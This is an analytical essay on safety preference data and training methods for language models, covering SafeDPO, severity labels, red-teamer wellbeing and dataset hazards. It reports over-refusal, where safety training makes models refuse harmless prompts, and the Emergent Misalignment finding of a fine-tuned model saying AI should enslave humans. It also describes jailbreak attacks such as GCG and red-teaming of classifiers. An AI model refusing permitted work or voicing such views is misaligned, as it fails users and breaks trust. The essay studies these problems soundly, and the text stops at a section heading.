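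After training on this data, one model's share of harmless replies rose from 71% to 97%, averaged over eight sets of dangerous prompts. It reached only 85% on a set of jailbreaks. The AI judge that decided whether replies were harmless had also helped label the training prompts, so the test could easily miss dangers that the judge overlooks. Most of the improvement came from the first 20,000 examples. Using all 53,101 added only about one percentage point, so more pairs of the same kind seem unlikely to eliminate the last few harmful replies.

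### How much of the data concerns catastrophe

Most of the harm in Anthropic's data was offensive or criminal, and little of it seems to have been catastrophic. Anthropic asked workers to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten groups. Four cover violence, drugs, theft and other crimes. The rest cover racist remarks, other offensive language, sexual material, invasions of privacy, pranks, and prompts that had nothing to do with harm. The groups on violence or illegal activities could include a few requests about nerve agents, but such requests were not common enough to form their own group.

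The dataset has no severity labels, so a mild prompt counts as much in training as a severe one. One worker tried to provoke the model by asking what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes. Workers' choice of topics also affects what models learn to refuse. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness ones. Chehbouni and colleagues found that training on the data can lead to needless refusals that affect some demographic groups more than others.

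Some of these topics carried over into later datasets. Wu and colleagues used conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming to find images and generate new prompts. Of their unsafe prompts, 34% concern violence and physical harm, and 25% concern illegal acts and regulated goods. Hate speech and cybersecurity account for about 9% each. None of their 12 categories is specifically about weapons or accidents that could kill large numbers of people.

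The Peking University dataset comes much closer to the subject. Its levels of severity look like this for threats to public health:

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight or limited harm that breaks no law | Cooking with stale ingredients |
| Moderate | Noticeable harm, including the death of individuals, that needs official or professional help | Discharging toxic waste without permission |
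| Severe | Harm to whole groups that needs national or international resources | Releasing a virus that causes a pandemic |

Language models wrote 77.6% of the dataset's questions, under instructions to produce them in sets of three that ranged from minor to severe harm. If the models followed those instructions and later filtering didn't change the balance much, roughly a quarter of all the questions were about severe harm.

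The levels still don't match Christiano's test for a catastrophe. Ji and colleagues classify the death of one person as moderate, but a car's designers would regard running over a pedestrian as catastrophic. An answer can also count as severe without helping anyone do anything, like the advice to use spear-phishing against a government database, which anyone could find in a newspaper. California's law would exclude it for that reason. The label seems to reflect how serious the crime would be rather than how much the answer contributes to it.

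Very dangerous answers were probably rare in the dataset. The models that wrote the answers had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were probably too small to give working instructions for a biological weapon. The annotation rules also treated questions as unmarkable if they required expert knowledge of fields such as computer science or physics. This is sensible when annotators can't judge an answer, but it removes the kind of question for which an accurate answer could be most dangerous. Anthropic's workers had a similar limitation. Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise the workers had, and the workers' ratings of how harmful and actionable the replies were showed no clear pattern.

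These datasets contain many questions about terrible things but probably few answers that would help cause them. Models trained on them may learn to avoid the subject, which gives some protection because a request for a real weapon recipe usually mentions the weapon. This helps less with dry technical material, which annotators also disagree about. When *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a stricter policy to the Peking University data, most of the labels that changed were for answers that stated dangerous facts in a neutral tone.

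Labels for severity could still be useful. Bai and colleagues suggest that penalising bad behaviour more heavily than the reward model's score does may improve a model's worst answers, and developers could use the labels to reserve the heaviest penalties for severe harm. For new answers, they would need a program that can tell how severe each one is. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier to do this. It caught 94% of the unsafe answers but correctly classified only 64% of those at the highest level of severity, so more than a third of the worst answers would not receive the heaviest penalty.

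## Choosing between two harmful answers

Raters often have to compare two unsafe answers. Meta's raters marked both replies unsafe in 35% of their safety comparisons for Llama 2. Someone who has to choose will usually pick the less harmful answer, which is reasonable. But the choice doesn't show how either answer compares with a refusal, so a system trained on it can end up doing harm more often.

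Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get back at a neighbour. It refuses in 40% of its replies, suggests letting down the neighbour's tyres in 30%, and explains how to poison him in the other 30%. Raters compare only the two harmful answers, and 95% of their recorded choices favour the tyre answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the tyre answer therefore scores 2.94 points higher than the poison answer. Nobody has compared the refusal with either answer, so its score depends on how the reward model generalises. Suppose its score is midway between the other two.

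With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal RLHF system's answers would change like this:

| Answer | Before training | Trained on "tyres beat poison" | "Refusal beats tyres" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40% | 22.5% | 96.0% |
| Tyres | 30% | 73.6% | 3.8% |
| Poison | 30% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| All harmful answers | 60% | 77.5% | 4.0% |

Training on the both-unsafe pair alone cuts poisoning advice by a factor of nearly eight, but raises the total share of harmful answers from 60% to more than 77%. Adding a second comparison, in which the refusal beats the tyre answer 95% of the time, cuts that share to 4%. The increase came from leaving out the safe option, not from showing people the poisoning answer.

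The 77% rate of harmful answers depends on how the reward model scores the refusal. The rate rises to 94% if the refusal scores as low as the poison answer, and falls to 44% if it scores as high as the tyres answer. Developers who train only on pairs where both answers are unsafe don't control that score.

### Giving unsafe answers a reward of minus infinity

One response is to throw both-unsafe pairs away. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, derive this from the rule that Dai and colleagues wrote down for Safe RLHF before relaxing it to a limit on the average: every answer must have a cost of zero or less. They build the rule into the reward:

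$$r_c(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y)\le 0\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is how helpful the answer is and $c$ is its cost. The ideal trained system multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r_c/\beta}$. For an unsafe answer this factor is $e^{-\infty}$, which is zero, so the system never gives one.

The next step is to work out which answer would win each comparison if people chose according to $r_c$:

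- If both answers are safe, the scores differ only in helpfulness, so the rater's choice stands.
- If one is safe and the other unsafe, the gap is infinite and the safe answer always wins. When the rater preferred the unsafe answer, the method swaps the two.
- If both are unsafe, the gap is minus infinity minus minus infinity, which has no value. The method discards the pair, on the grounds that the ideal system would never give either answer.

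SafeDPO then runs ordinary DPO on the altered data. It also adds a margin that pushes the two answers further apart when one is safe and the other isn't. It needs only a helpfulness comparison between the two answers and a safe-or-unsafe label for each.

The penalty doesn't have to be infinite to have much the same effect. A proof in the appendix gives a finite penalty $C$ that keeps the ideal system's unsafe answers below a chosen share $\varepsilon$:

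$$C \;\ge\; (r_{\max}-r_{\min}) + \beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards, and $\delta$ is the smallest share of safe answers that the starting model gives to any prompt. If rewards span 10 points, the penalty weight is 1 and at least 40% of the starting model's answers to every prompt are safe, a penalty of about 24 is enough to keep unsafe answers to one in a million. Comparisons with a 5% error rate can produce a gap of at most 2.94. SafeDPO can impose a gap of 24 because it takes the penalty from the labels.

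Actual training falls short of the ideal. Five people labelled answers to 100 test-set questions and judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 43% of the starting model's. About one SafeDPO answer in 18 was still unsafe. Turning up the penalty doesn't fix this. Kim and colleagues found that a margin of 50 made the model less helpful, and they warn that very large margins can make training degenerate. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties from 5 to 50 on a small model with a related method. A penalty of 30 worked best, and the share of harmless answers fell at 40 and above.

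### Filtering pairs and reversing them

Kim and colleagues also tested a simpler method, DPO-SafeBetter, which removes every pair in which the preferred answer is unsafe. The table compares it with SafeDPO and two other ways of using the same data, all with a margin of 10. Separate models scored helpfulness and harm. On the helpfulness scale, the starting model scores 0 and a model trained with DPO on helpfulness, without a margin, scores 10.

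| Method | Treatment of the pairs | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Helpful | Ranks them by helpfulness | 9.2 | 51.6% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | Drops those with an unsafe winner | 8.8 | 62.1% |
| DPO-Harmless | Ranks them by harm | 3.4 | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO | Reverses or drops those with an unsafe winner | 4.9 | 97.2% |

The gap was even wider on XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, where all of SafeDPO's answers were harmless, compared with 26.5% of DPO-SafeBetter's. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the 250 harmless prompts, while DPO-SafeBetter refused 0.4%.

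Kim and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't enough, which seems right. But their result is not evidence for discarding both-unsafe pairs, because both methods discard them. Apart from the margin, the two methods differ only in what they do when the rater found an unsafe answer more helpful than a safe one. A typical case is a working burglary plan paired with a refusal. DPO-SafeBetter drops such pairs, so it learns only from pairs in which the safe answer was also more helpful. SafeDPO keeps them but reverses the preference, so it learns to refuse when a harmful answer would have been useful.

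Another experiment suggests that most of SafeDPO's advantage comes from the reversal. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data in which every harmful question already had a safe winner and an unsafe loser. SafeDPO therefore had nothing to reverse for those questions, and its advantage over plain DPO mostly disappeared. Models trained with SafeDPO gave safe answers to direct harmful requests about two percentage points more often than those trained with plain DPO, but all three did worse against GCG, an attack that adds computer-generated text to the prompt. One of them gave safe answers 47% of the time under this attack, compared with 65% when trained with plain DPO.

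### How many pairs are left

Discarding both-unsafe pairs can remove most of a dataset. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* built a cleaner dataset, PiKacHHU, by using GPT-4o-mini to label every answer in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from Anthropic's data. Of these, 10,931 pairs (11.8%) passed its filter.

In the Peking University data, the judge found 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe. The paper describes the labels as "effectively inverted", and gives the example of someone asking how to hide a licence plate to get free petrol. The preferred answer suggests putting the plate in the boot, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. That label looks wrong, but the overall numbers don't show that the labels are generally inverted. Subtracting the other categories shows that both answers were unsafe in about 82% of pairs, and that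 the preferred answer was unsafe and the rejected one safe in only about 0.3%. In most pairs, annotators had to choose the less harmful of two harmful answers, and they may mostly have chosen correctly.

In the Anthropic data, the judge found 87.2% of the rejected answers safe. The paper attributes this to "rejected" meaning less helpful in this dataset, not less safe. According to Bai and colleagues' description of how they collected the data, this is true only of the helpfulness part, because workers in the harmlessness part chose the more harmful reply. *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) instead overstates the difference in safety by treating the harmlessness part as pairs of one harmless and one harmful reply, although many of the preferred replies there are harmful.

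GPT-4o-mini labeled only 6.6% of the preferred Anthropic replies unsafe, while Chehbouni and colleagues judged 43.7% of those in the harmlessness part harmful. The sample may explain part of the difference if it included many helpfulness pairs, but GPT-4o-mini also erred toward labeling answers safe. Two of the paper's authors checked 200 answers that trained and untrained models had given to other harmful prompts. They judged 13 of the 100 answers labeled safe to be unsafe, but only one of the 100 labeled unsafe to be safe. If GPT-4o-mini made similar errors on the two datasets, some of the preferred answers labeled "safe" in PiKacHHU are harmful.

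### When a safety label is wrong

SafeDPO's derivation assumes that every label is correct. A harmless answer wrongly labelled unsafe gets a reward of minus infinity, and raters can't correct this by preferring the answer to a refusal, because the method reverses that preference.

Missing a harmful answer is worse. Suppose a pair contains a crude threat and a dry, workable recipe for a poison, and the labeller notices only the threat. The method should have discarded this pair, but instead it treats the recipe as safe. It then automatically prefers the recipe, with an added margin, even if every rater considered it the more dangerous of the two.

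This could happen often in a dataset like the Peking University one. Of every 100 pairs, about 82 are both-unsafe, 16 have one safe answer and 2 have two. If each label is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, about eight of the 82 both-unsafe pairs will have exactly one wrong label. Because both-unsafe pairs are so common, those eight would make up about a third of all the pairs that SafeDPO treats as a safe answer against an unsafe one.

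If harmful answers get a reward of minus infinity, any answer that might be harmful also has an expected reward of minus infinity, even if developers are 99.9% sure it is safe. This includes almost any useful answer about chemistry. With a penalty of 24 points, a 0.1% chance of harm would lower an answer's expected reward by only 0.024 points.

Developers can use scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, use two filters, where $S$ is a risk score between 0 and 1:

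$$S(y_w)<\tau_{\text{winner}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |S(y_l)-S(y_w)|>\tau_{\text{margin}}$$

The winner filter requires the preferred answer $y_w$ to be acceptable in itself, which stops the model from learning that one harmful answer is better than another. The margin filter requires a clear difference between the two answers. For toxic language, the researchers set the winner threshold at 0.5 and the margin threshold at 0.3. A pair scoring 0.6 and 0.95 fails the winner filter, a pair scoring 0.45 and 0.6 fails the margin filter, and a pair scoring 0.2 and 0.9 passes both.

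As written, the margin filter ignores which answer is riskier, so a winner scoring 0.45 could pass against a loser scoring 0.1. This should be rare in practice, because the researchers take the least toxic answer from a safer model as the winner. The bigger weakness is that the score measures toxic language. A politely worded recipe for a nerve agent would probably score low and could pass as an acceptable winner. Arif and colleagues therefore used a safety classifier for harmful requests and kept only pairs in which it judged one answer safe and the other unsafe.

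### Safe answers can lose probability too

Training on a pair can go wrong even when the right answer wins, because DPO depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the only comparison in the example of the neighbour's tyres is "refusal beats tyres", and it holds 95% of the time, training should make the refusal about 19 times as likely as before, relative to the tyres. A model that nearly always refuses can satisfy this, but so can one that refuses 20% of the time, suggests the tyres 0.8% of the time and explains how to poison the neighbour the other 79.2%. This second model fits the comparison almost perfectly, even though it refuses half as often as before and explains poisoning more than twice as often.

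Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. *Suan* reports it in both DPO and SafeDPO. As Google's Gemma-2 trained on safety comparisons, the preferred answers became much less likely than in the starting model. SafeDPO's reordering doesn't prevent this, because its formula still depends only on the gap between the two answers.

The observed effects of displacement were less alarming than it sounds. Across eight model families, models trained with DPO and SafeDPO still resisted harmful requests very well, but they refused too many harmless ones and gave worse answers. A particular refusal can become less likely while refusals in general become more likely, so the lost probability may have gone mostly to other refusals and poor text rather than to harmful answers.

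*Suan*'s own method adds a penalty when the probability of either answer moves away from its starting value. This largely prevented the displacement and reduced needless refusals. But the penalty also applies to rejected answers, so it makes it harder to push a harmful answer's probability towards zero. This compromise is reasonable when the harmful answer is a rude reply, but makes little sense when it is catastrophic.

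Comparisons that include the severe answer also help. If the training data for the neighbour example included "refusal beats poison" or "tyres beat poison", the model with 79.2% poisonings would fit that data badly. Pairs of unsafe answers can therefore help keep the worst answers from becoming more likely, although pairing the worst answer with a refusal can do the same.

### Reasons to keep the pair

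The best reason to keep both-unsafe pairs is that some harms are much worse than others. Suppose raters compare the refusal with each harmful answer, and the refusal wins 95% of the time in both cases. Because of the cap on score gaps, the tyre answer and the poisoning answer get the same score, and the ideal system gives each 3.7% of the time. If raters also compare the two harmful answers equally often, and the tyre answer wins 95% of the time, the poisoning answer falls to 0.7% and the tyre answer rises to 6.9%. Harmful answers rise slightly in total, from 7.3% to 7.6%, but most people would accept that in exchange for much less poisoning advice.

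This works only if raters judge harm. SafeDPO's data records which answer is more helpful, and the more helpful of two poison recipes is probably the one that works. Nguyen and colleagues' formula shows what would happen if developers kept such pairs and used a finite penalty:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-C\,(s_a-s_b)\right]$$

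Each of two answers to the same prompt is labelled 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and the penalty depends on the difference between the labels. If both answers are unsafe, the difference is zero and the penalty cancels out, so the ideal trained system would favour whichever harmful answer people found more helpful. Kim and colleagues were therefore right to discard these pairs from their own data, but developers who have asked separately about harm have less reason to discard them.

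The DPO-Harmless result is the closest thing to a test of keeping pairs in which both answers are unsafe. The method was trained on harm judgments that included these pairs, and 93.9% of its answers were harmless, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO. The pairs may not explain the difference, because DPO-Harmless also ranked pairs of safe answers by harm rather than helpfulness. At least on this test, keeping the unsafe pairs did little damage as long as the data also contained plenty of safe answers. But the test counted harmful answers without measuring their severity, so it could not detect the main benefit that keeping the pairs is supposed to bring.

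A ranking still doesn't record how much worse one harm is than another. Feng and colleagues tried to estimate this automatically. They had a language model give harmful answers to about 500 harmful requests, paired each answer with a stock refusal, and averaged the differences between the model's internal representations of the two. They treated this average as a "direction of safety", measured how far apart each pair of answers lay along it, and sorted the distances into a few levels to use as margins. Adding these margins made reward models about two percentage points more accurate at choosing the harmless answer. But a direction built from refusals may mostly measure how much an answer resembles a refusal, in which case it would do little to show which of two detailed recipes could kill more people.

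A second reason to keep both-unsafe pairs is that the model in training may still be unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues drop these pairs because ranking two answers that the ideal system would almost never give provides no useful training signal. That is a good argument once the model is safe, and *Suan* adds that DPO gives a pair of very unlikely answers as much weight as a pair of likely ones. But the argument is weaker early in training. If a model gives harmful answers 85% of the time, two random answers to the same prompt will both be harmful in 72% of cases, and discarding those pairs wastes most of the raters' work.

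However, such models can improve a great deal without them. Other developers had removed the safety training from the three models trained on PiKacHHU. On three sets of harmful requests, these models gave harmful answers about 85% of the time. Ordinary DPO on roughly 7,400 of the cleaned pairs reduced this to 23.5%, while needless refusals stayed below 2%. The paper didn't compare the cleaned data with the original data, so it doesn't show whether the discarded pairs would have helped or hurt.

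Developers can also avoid the waste by adding a refusal to each pair of unsafe answers. The refusal ranks above both, which gives two new comparisons without more human ratings, and the rater's original choice still shows which harm is worse. A refusal that explains what is wrong with the particular request is probably better than a stock phrase, since Zhang and colleagues found that models lose stock refusals more easily in later training.

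The hardest cases have no good option to add. SafeDPO's proofs assume that the starting model gives some minimum share of safe answers to every prompt, and Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a chatbot can always refuse. An AI agent running a power grid has no equivalent safe refusal. If supply suddenly falls short, doing nothing could bring down the whole grid, so the agent may have to cut off either a hospital with an ageing backup generator or a district where people depend on ventilators at home. If every option has a reward of minus infinity, the ideal system's formula divides zero by zero and gives no guidance.

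Here designers have a good reason to ask people to choose between catastrophes, preferably long before the shortage and with plenty of time to think. But the grid agent can make the same mistake as the chatbot that learned to recommend letting down tyres. If its training includes only choices between the hospital and the district, it may cut off the district even when it could start a reserve power station. Its training therefore also needs cases in which the reserve is available and people choose it.

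## The cost of producing dangerous options and showing them to people

A comparison with a catastrophic option may not be worth making even if it teaches the learner something. Someone has to write the dangerous answer, or get a model to write it, and usually someone has to read it. The text then stays in a dataset, where it could help an attacker, and training on it might change the model in unintended ways.

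Since the most upsetting text is often not the most dangerous, measures that protect raters do little to secure the dataset.

### What the work does to people

Few studies cover red-teamers. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or red-team content and interviewed 22, but only nine respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming. In interviews, workers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own values. One had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers talk. People could feel worse about themselves as they got better at making a model misbehave. The survey results were milder, with respondents on average rating their sleep between fair and good and rarely having nightmares or intrusive thoughts.

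Red-teaming may be harder on people than moderation because a red-teamer has to play the attacker. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) support this with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. Participants still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the character communicated only by text. The inference is reasonable, but Pendse and colleagues collected no data on red-teamers, and they acknowledge that the workers in Anthropic's 2022 study felt positive about the task.

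Most of the numbers come from content moderators, who review posts, images and videos for social media companies. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 of them outside the United States. On questionnaires, about 26% scored above the cutoff for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and nearly half scored above the cutoff for depression. The study also compared 19 American moderators with 26 data labellers and support workers who did not expect to see distressing material. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cutoff, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one, so the questionnaires probably overstate PTSD. Three of the moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with nobody in the other group. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so the study can't show that the job caused the difference.

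Employers seem to have a large effect on content moderators' distress. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company and found moderate to severe distress in about 24%. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, gave the same questionnaire to 134 current and former moderators in Africa, and 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. They recruited through moderators' online groups, where people with grievances may be more likely to respond, which may explain some of the gap. But the 15 people they interviewed also described expired work permits, poor pay and toxic workplaces. An employer could fix all of these without changing what moderators read.

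How often people see distressing material may matter too. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw it daily were more distressed than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less often than that were about as distressed as the weekly or monthly group. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between distress and hours per day, but few of their moderators spent more than about four hours a day on such material, so the study may have had too little variation to detect one.

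Developers could reduce raters' daily exposure by spreading dangerous comparisons thinly among ordinary ones, but people miss dangers more often when dangers are rare. The remedy was to raise the share of dangers, which increases exposure. Heavy exposure may also make raters' labels less accurate. *AURA* reports that one moderator said becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud their judgment.

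### Protections with some evidence behind them

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists the usual protections: warnings, opt-outs, breaks, monitoring people's mood and letting them choose topics they can tolerate. These are sensible and easy to provide, but letting people choose topics leaves gaps in the data. Anthropic let its workers choose, and few seem to have chosen catastrophic topics.

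Pendse and colleagues borrow further ideas from actors and therapists. Red-teamers could "de-role" after a session, for instance by keeping a separate username for playing the attacker, and they could talk with other red-teamers about how the work felt. Managers could vary the projects they assign. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of this helps red-teamers.

Support services have a mixed record. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used them had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but not significantly less distress. The moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed found company wellness programmes ineffective. All nine red-teamers in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but only five used it. Outside help can also be hard to find, since many reviewers live in countries such as Kenya, which has 0.2 mental health professionals per 100,000 people according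 to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025).

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators who had access to resilience training at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Average secondary trauma scores stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, while burnout rose slightly. These results are hard to interpret because there was no comparison group, only 131 people were left at the last measurement, and the researchers work for TaskUs.

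The best-tested protection treats memories after they form. *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* (Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 99 British health workers who had at least three intrusive memories a week. One group briefly recalled a memory and then played Tetris for 20 minutes, picturing the blocks rotating. Another group listened to Mozart, and a third got no new treatment. In the fourth week, the Tetris group had a median of 0.5 intrusive memories, compared with 5 in each of the other groups. The treatment could well help people who review videos, but its benefit to people who read text all day is less clear because it targets mental images. It would do nothing for the guilt of having coaxed a model into planning a murder.

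### A dataset that helps the wrong people

A dataset of working weapons instructions would be dangerous if someone stole it. The collection can be more dangerous than its parts, even if each part is already public, because much of the work is finding the right information and discarding what's wrong. If experts have checked the answers, the thief also learns which ones to trust.

Comparison labels add to the hazard because they record which of two answers is more harmful or more useful. Someone who wants the harmful answer can use them just as well as someone who wants to avoid it. Asking about helpfulness and harm separately is otherwise good practice, but it makes the labels more informative to both people.

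Developers also need a model that will write the dangerous answers. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the usual difficulty in building pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. A large Llama model wrote the refusals, but Llama models tended to refuse some of the requests for harmful answers, so Hermes 3, a more weakly aligned model, wrote the harmful answers. This was probably a minor risk with models of that generation. A 2026 model that can write correct weapons instructions, without safeguards against doing so, would be more dangerous to leave unguarded than any dataset it wrote.

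A company could delete the text after training, but then it couldn't check the labels later or train the next model on them without producing the dangerous answers again.

These hazards apply only to text that adds to what an attacker could already do. For weapons instructions, the hazards are severe enough that a modest gain in training wouldn't justify building a large dataset that many raters can read.

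### Whether harmful text spreads misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws but doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

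One control experiment kept the flawed code but had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained on those examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone didn't cause the misalignment in the original experiment. The model in that experiment seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people flawed code.

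In that experiment the model learned to imitate the flawed code. In a comparison between a refusal and a harmful answer, the harmful answer is what the model should avoid, and the mathematics differs accordingly. For one pair, DPO moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta k\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\;-\;\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

where $\nabla$ denotes the change in the parameters that would raise a quantity fastest, and $k$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Imitation uses only the first term, which makes a text more likely. The rejected answer $y_l$ appears only in the second term, whose minus sign makes it less likely.

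This suggests that harmful text is much safer as a rejected option. But Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) find in *Rethinking DPO* that rejected answers dominate the DPO loss, which often prevents the preferred answers from becoming more likely. This happens because the loss depends on the logarithm of each answer's probability. If a refusal has a probability of 1% and a harmful answer 0.01%, a small change in the harmful answer's probability affects the loss 100 times as much as the same change in the refusal's. As in the example of the neighbour's tyres, training can lower the loss by making one harmful answer rarer, whatever replaces it.

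No study settles whether broad misbehaviour can spread from harmful text that appears only as the rejected option. Training with DPO on the cleaned PiKacHHU pairs, where the harmful answer always lost, made models much less harmful, which is reassuring. However, the researchers tested those models on harmful requests, while Betley and colleagues found misbehaviour by asking about unrelated subjects. A fairly easy direct test would be to use Betley and colleagues' coding requests, train a model with DPO to prefer secure code to flawed code, and ask it the same unrelated questions.

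Until someone does this, the greater worry is that the preferred answer in a comparison will itself be harmful. This happens whenever both answers are unsafe, as in much of Anthropic's 2022 data. It matters because the usual DPO recipe begins by training the model to imitate the preferred answers. The risk is lower for developers who use a separate reward model, because the chatbot then trains on its own answers and their scores, never on the text of the comparisons.

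### Softer descriptions and harmless stand-ins

Replacing a dangerous answer with a description removes the details that make it usable, and it might also spare the rater some distress. *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) tested something similar with 80 people in South Korea, who each judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group read the original comments, and another read versions in which a language model had softened the offensive expressions.

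Three-quarters of the people who saw softened wording thought it protected them, but their mood and fatigue worsened about as much as everyone else's. They decided which comments to delete about as accurately as the group that read the originals (80% compared with 79%), but took an average of 26 minutes instead of 18. They also rated the hateful comments as less severe, at 3.66 out of 5 compared with 3.94.

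Hateful comments aren't catastrophic, and softening a few words changes less than summarising a recipe does. Still, the pattern fits what people judge well and what they judge poorly. A description may be enough for someone to call an answer unacceptable, but it can change how bad they think it is. Designers who want to measure how bad a catastrophe would be should be wary of describing it in euphemisms.

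Designers could go further and replace the dangerous content with a harmless stand-in. For example, they could forbid a test chatbot to reveal how to cook a particular stew, then have people compare its answers and try to get the recipe out of it. Like a weapon recipe, a stew recipe consists of steps, some of which matter more than others, and an answer can give away too much without naming the product. Because the recipe is harmless, raters could see everything and the team could publish the dataset.

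A stand-in like this is useful for testing a training method, for example by measuring how many comparisons a model needs before it stops leaking the recipe. But it can't teach a model to tell safe from dangerous information in real chemistry. Redwood's project with fictional injuries is the best evidence on both points. It gave useful information about adversarial training without endangering anyone, but nobody knows how much of what the classifier learned would have applied to a real catastrophe.

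### Letting a model judge by written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgments about harm with a model's. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each request, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers then train a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness.

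The researchers generated about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons this way without asking anyone which answer was more harmful. People who tested the resulting models found them less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm, and the new models were rarely evasive. So the method spares people from reading nearly all of the harmful answers, and it can produce better models.

A model judge doesn't click the wrong button, and it can report a probability instead of a bare choice. If it is 99.9% sure that a refusal is better than a recipe for poison, the Bradley–Terry model gives a score gap of 6.9, well above the limit of 2.94 that a 5% human error rate imposes. In practice, this advantage can disappear. When Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had the judge reason step by step, it became overconfident, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The largest gap that allows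 is

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

which makes the recorded difference between a refusal and a catastrophe smaller than it would be with careless human raters.

The method doesn't eliminate dangerous text either. People wrote roughly 42,000 of the requests, and the model's first drafts contained whatever harmful text those requests drew out. The judge can also recognise only dangers that people described in its training data. If a company removes weapons material from that data to make its models safer, the judge may get worse at recognising a weapon recipe, and no human rater is there to notice what it misses.

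### Filters trained on synthetic examples

Developers can use written principles to train a separate filter without any comparisons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is the best-known example. Models generate harmful and harmless examples from a list of what is forbidden and allowed, and classifiers learn to tell them apart. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none found a jailbreak that by itself got answers to most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

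This is stronger evidence than most of the alternatives have, because people with good reason to succeed spent a long time trying to break the system. But they were looking for one method that worked on most questions, and someone planning an attack may need only one answer.

Adding synthetic examples of permitted content, such as ordinary chemistry, significantly improved the classifiers, even though their training data already included a fixed set of harmless conversations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea on a larger scale. Of its roughly 1.26 million training and test prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but closely resemble harmful ones, and 17% are ordinary. Designers can therefore teach a classifier much of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts with text that is safe for anyone to read.

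HaloGuard checks what users ask, so its dataset needs dangerous requests but no dangerous answers. A question like "How do I make a nerve agent?" is harmless to store. But a filter that checks only questions can't catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking one. That requires a filter that reads answers, which has to be trained on dangerous answers or good imitations of them, and a dataset of those is hazardous.

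Synthetic examples may not resemble real ones closely enough. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used uncensored models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan. An automatic check classed 184 of the rewrites as harmful, and language models responded to them much as they did to the originals. That's mildly encouraging, but the rewrites stayed close to real posts. A model that invents an attack from a written rule has no original to copy, and it may never invent the attacks that real people would try.

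### Experts for the few worst categories

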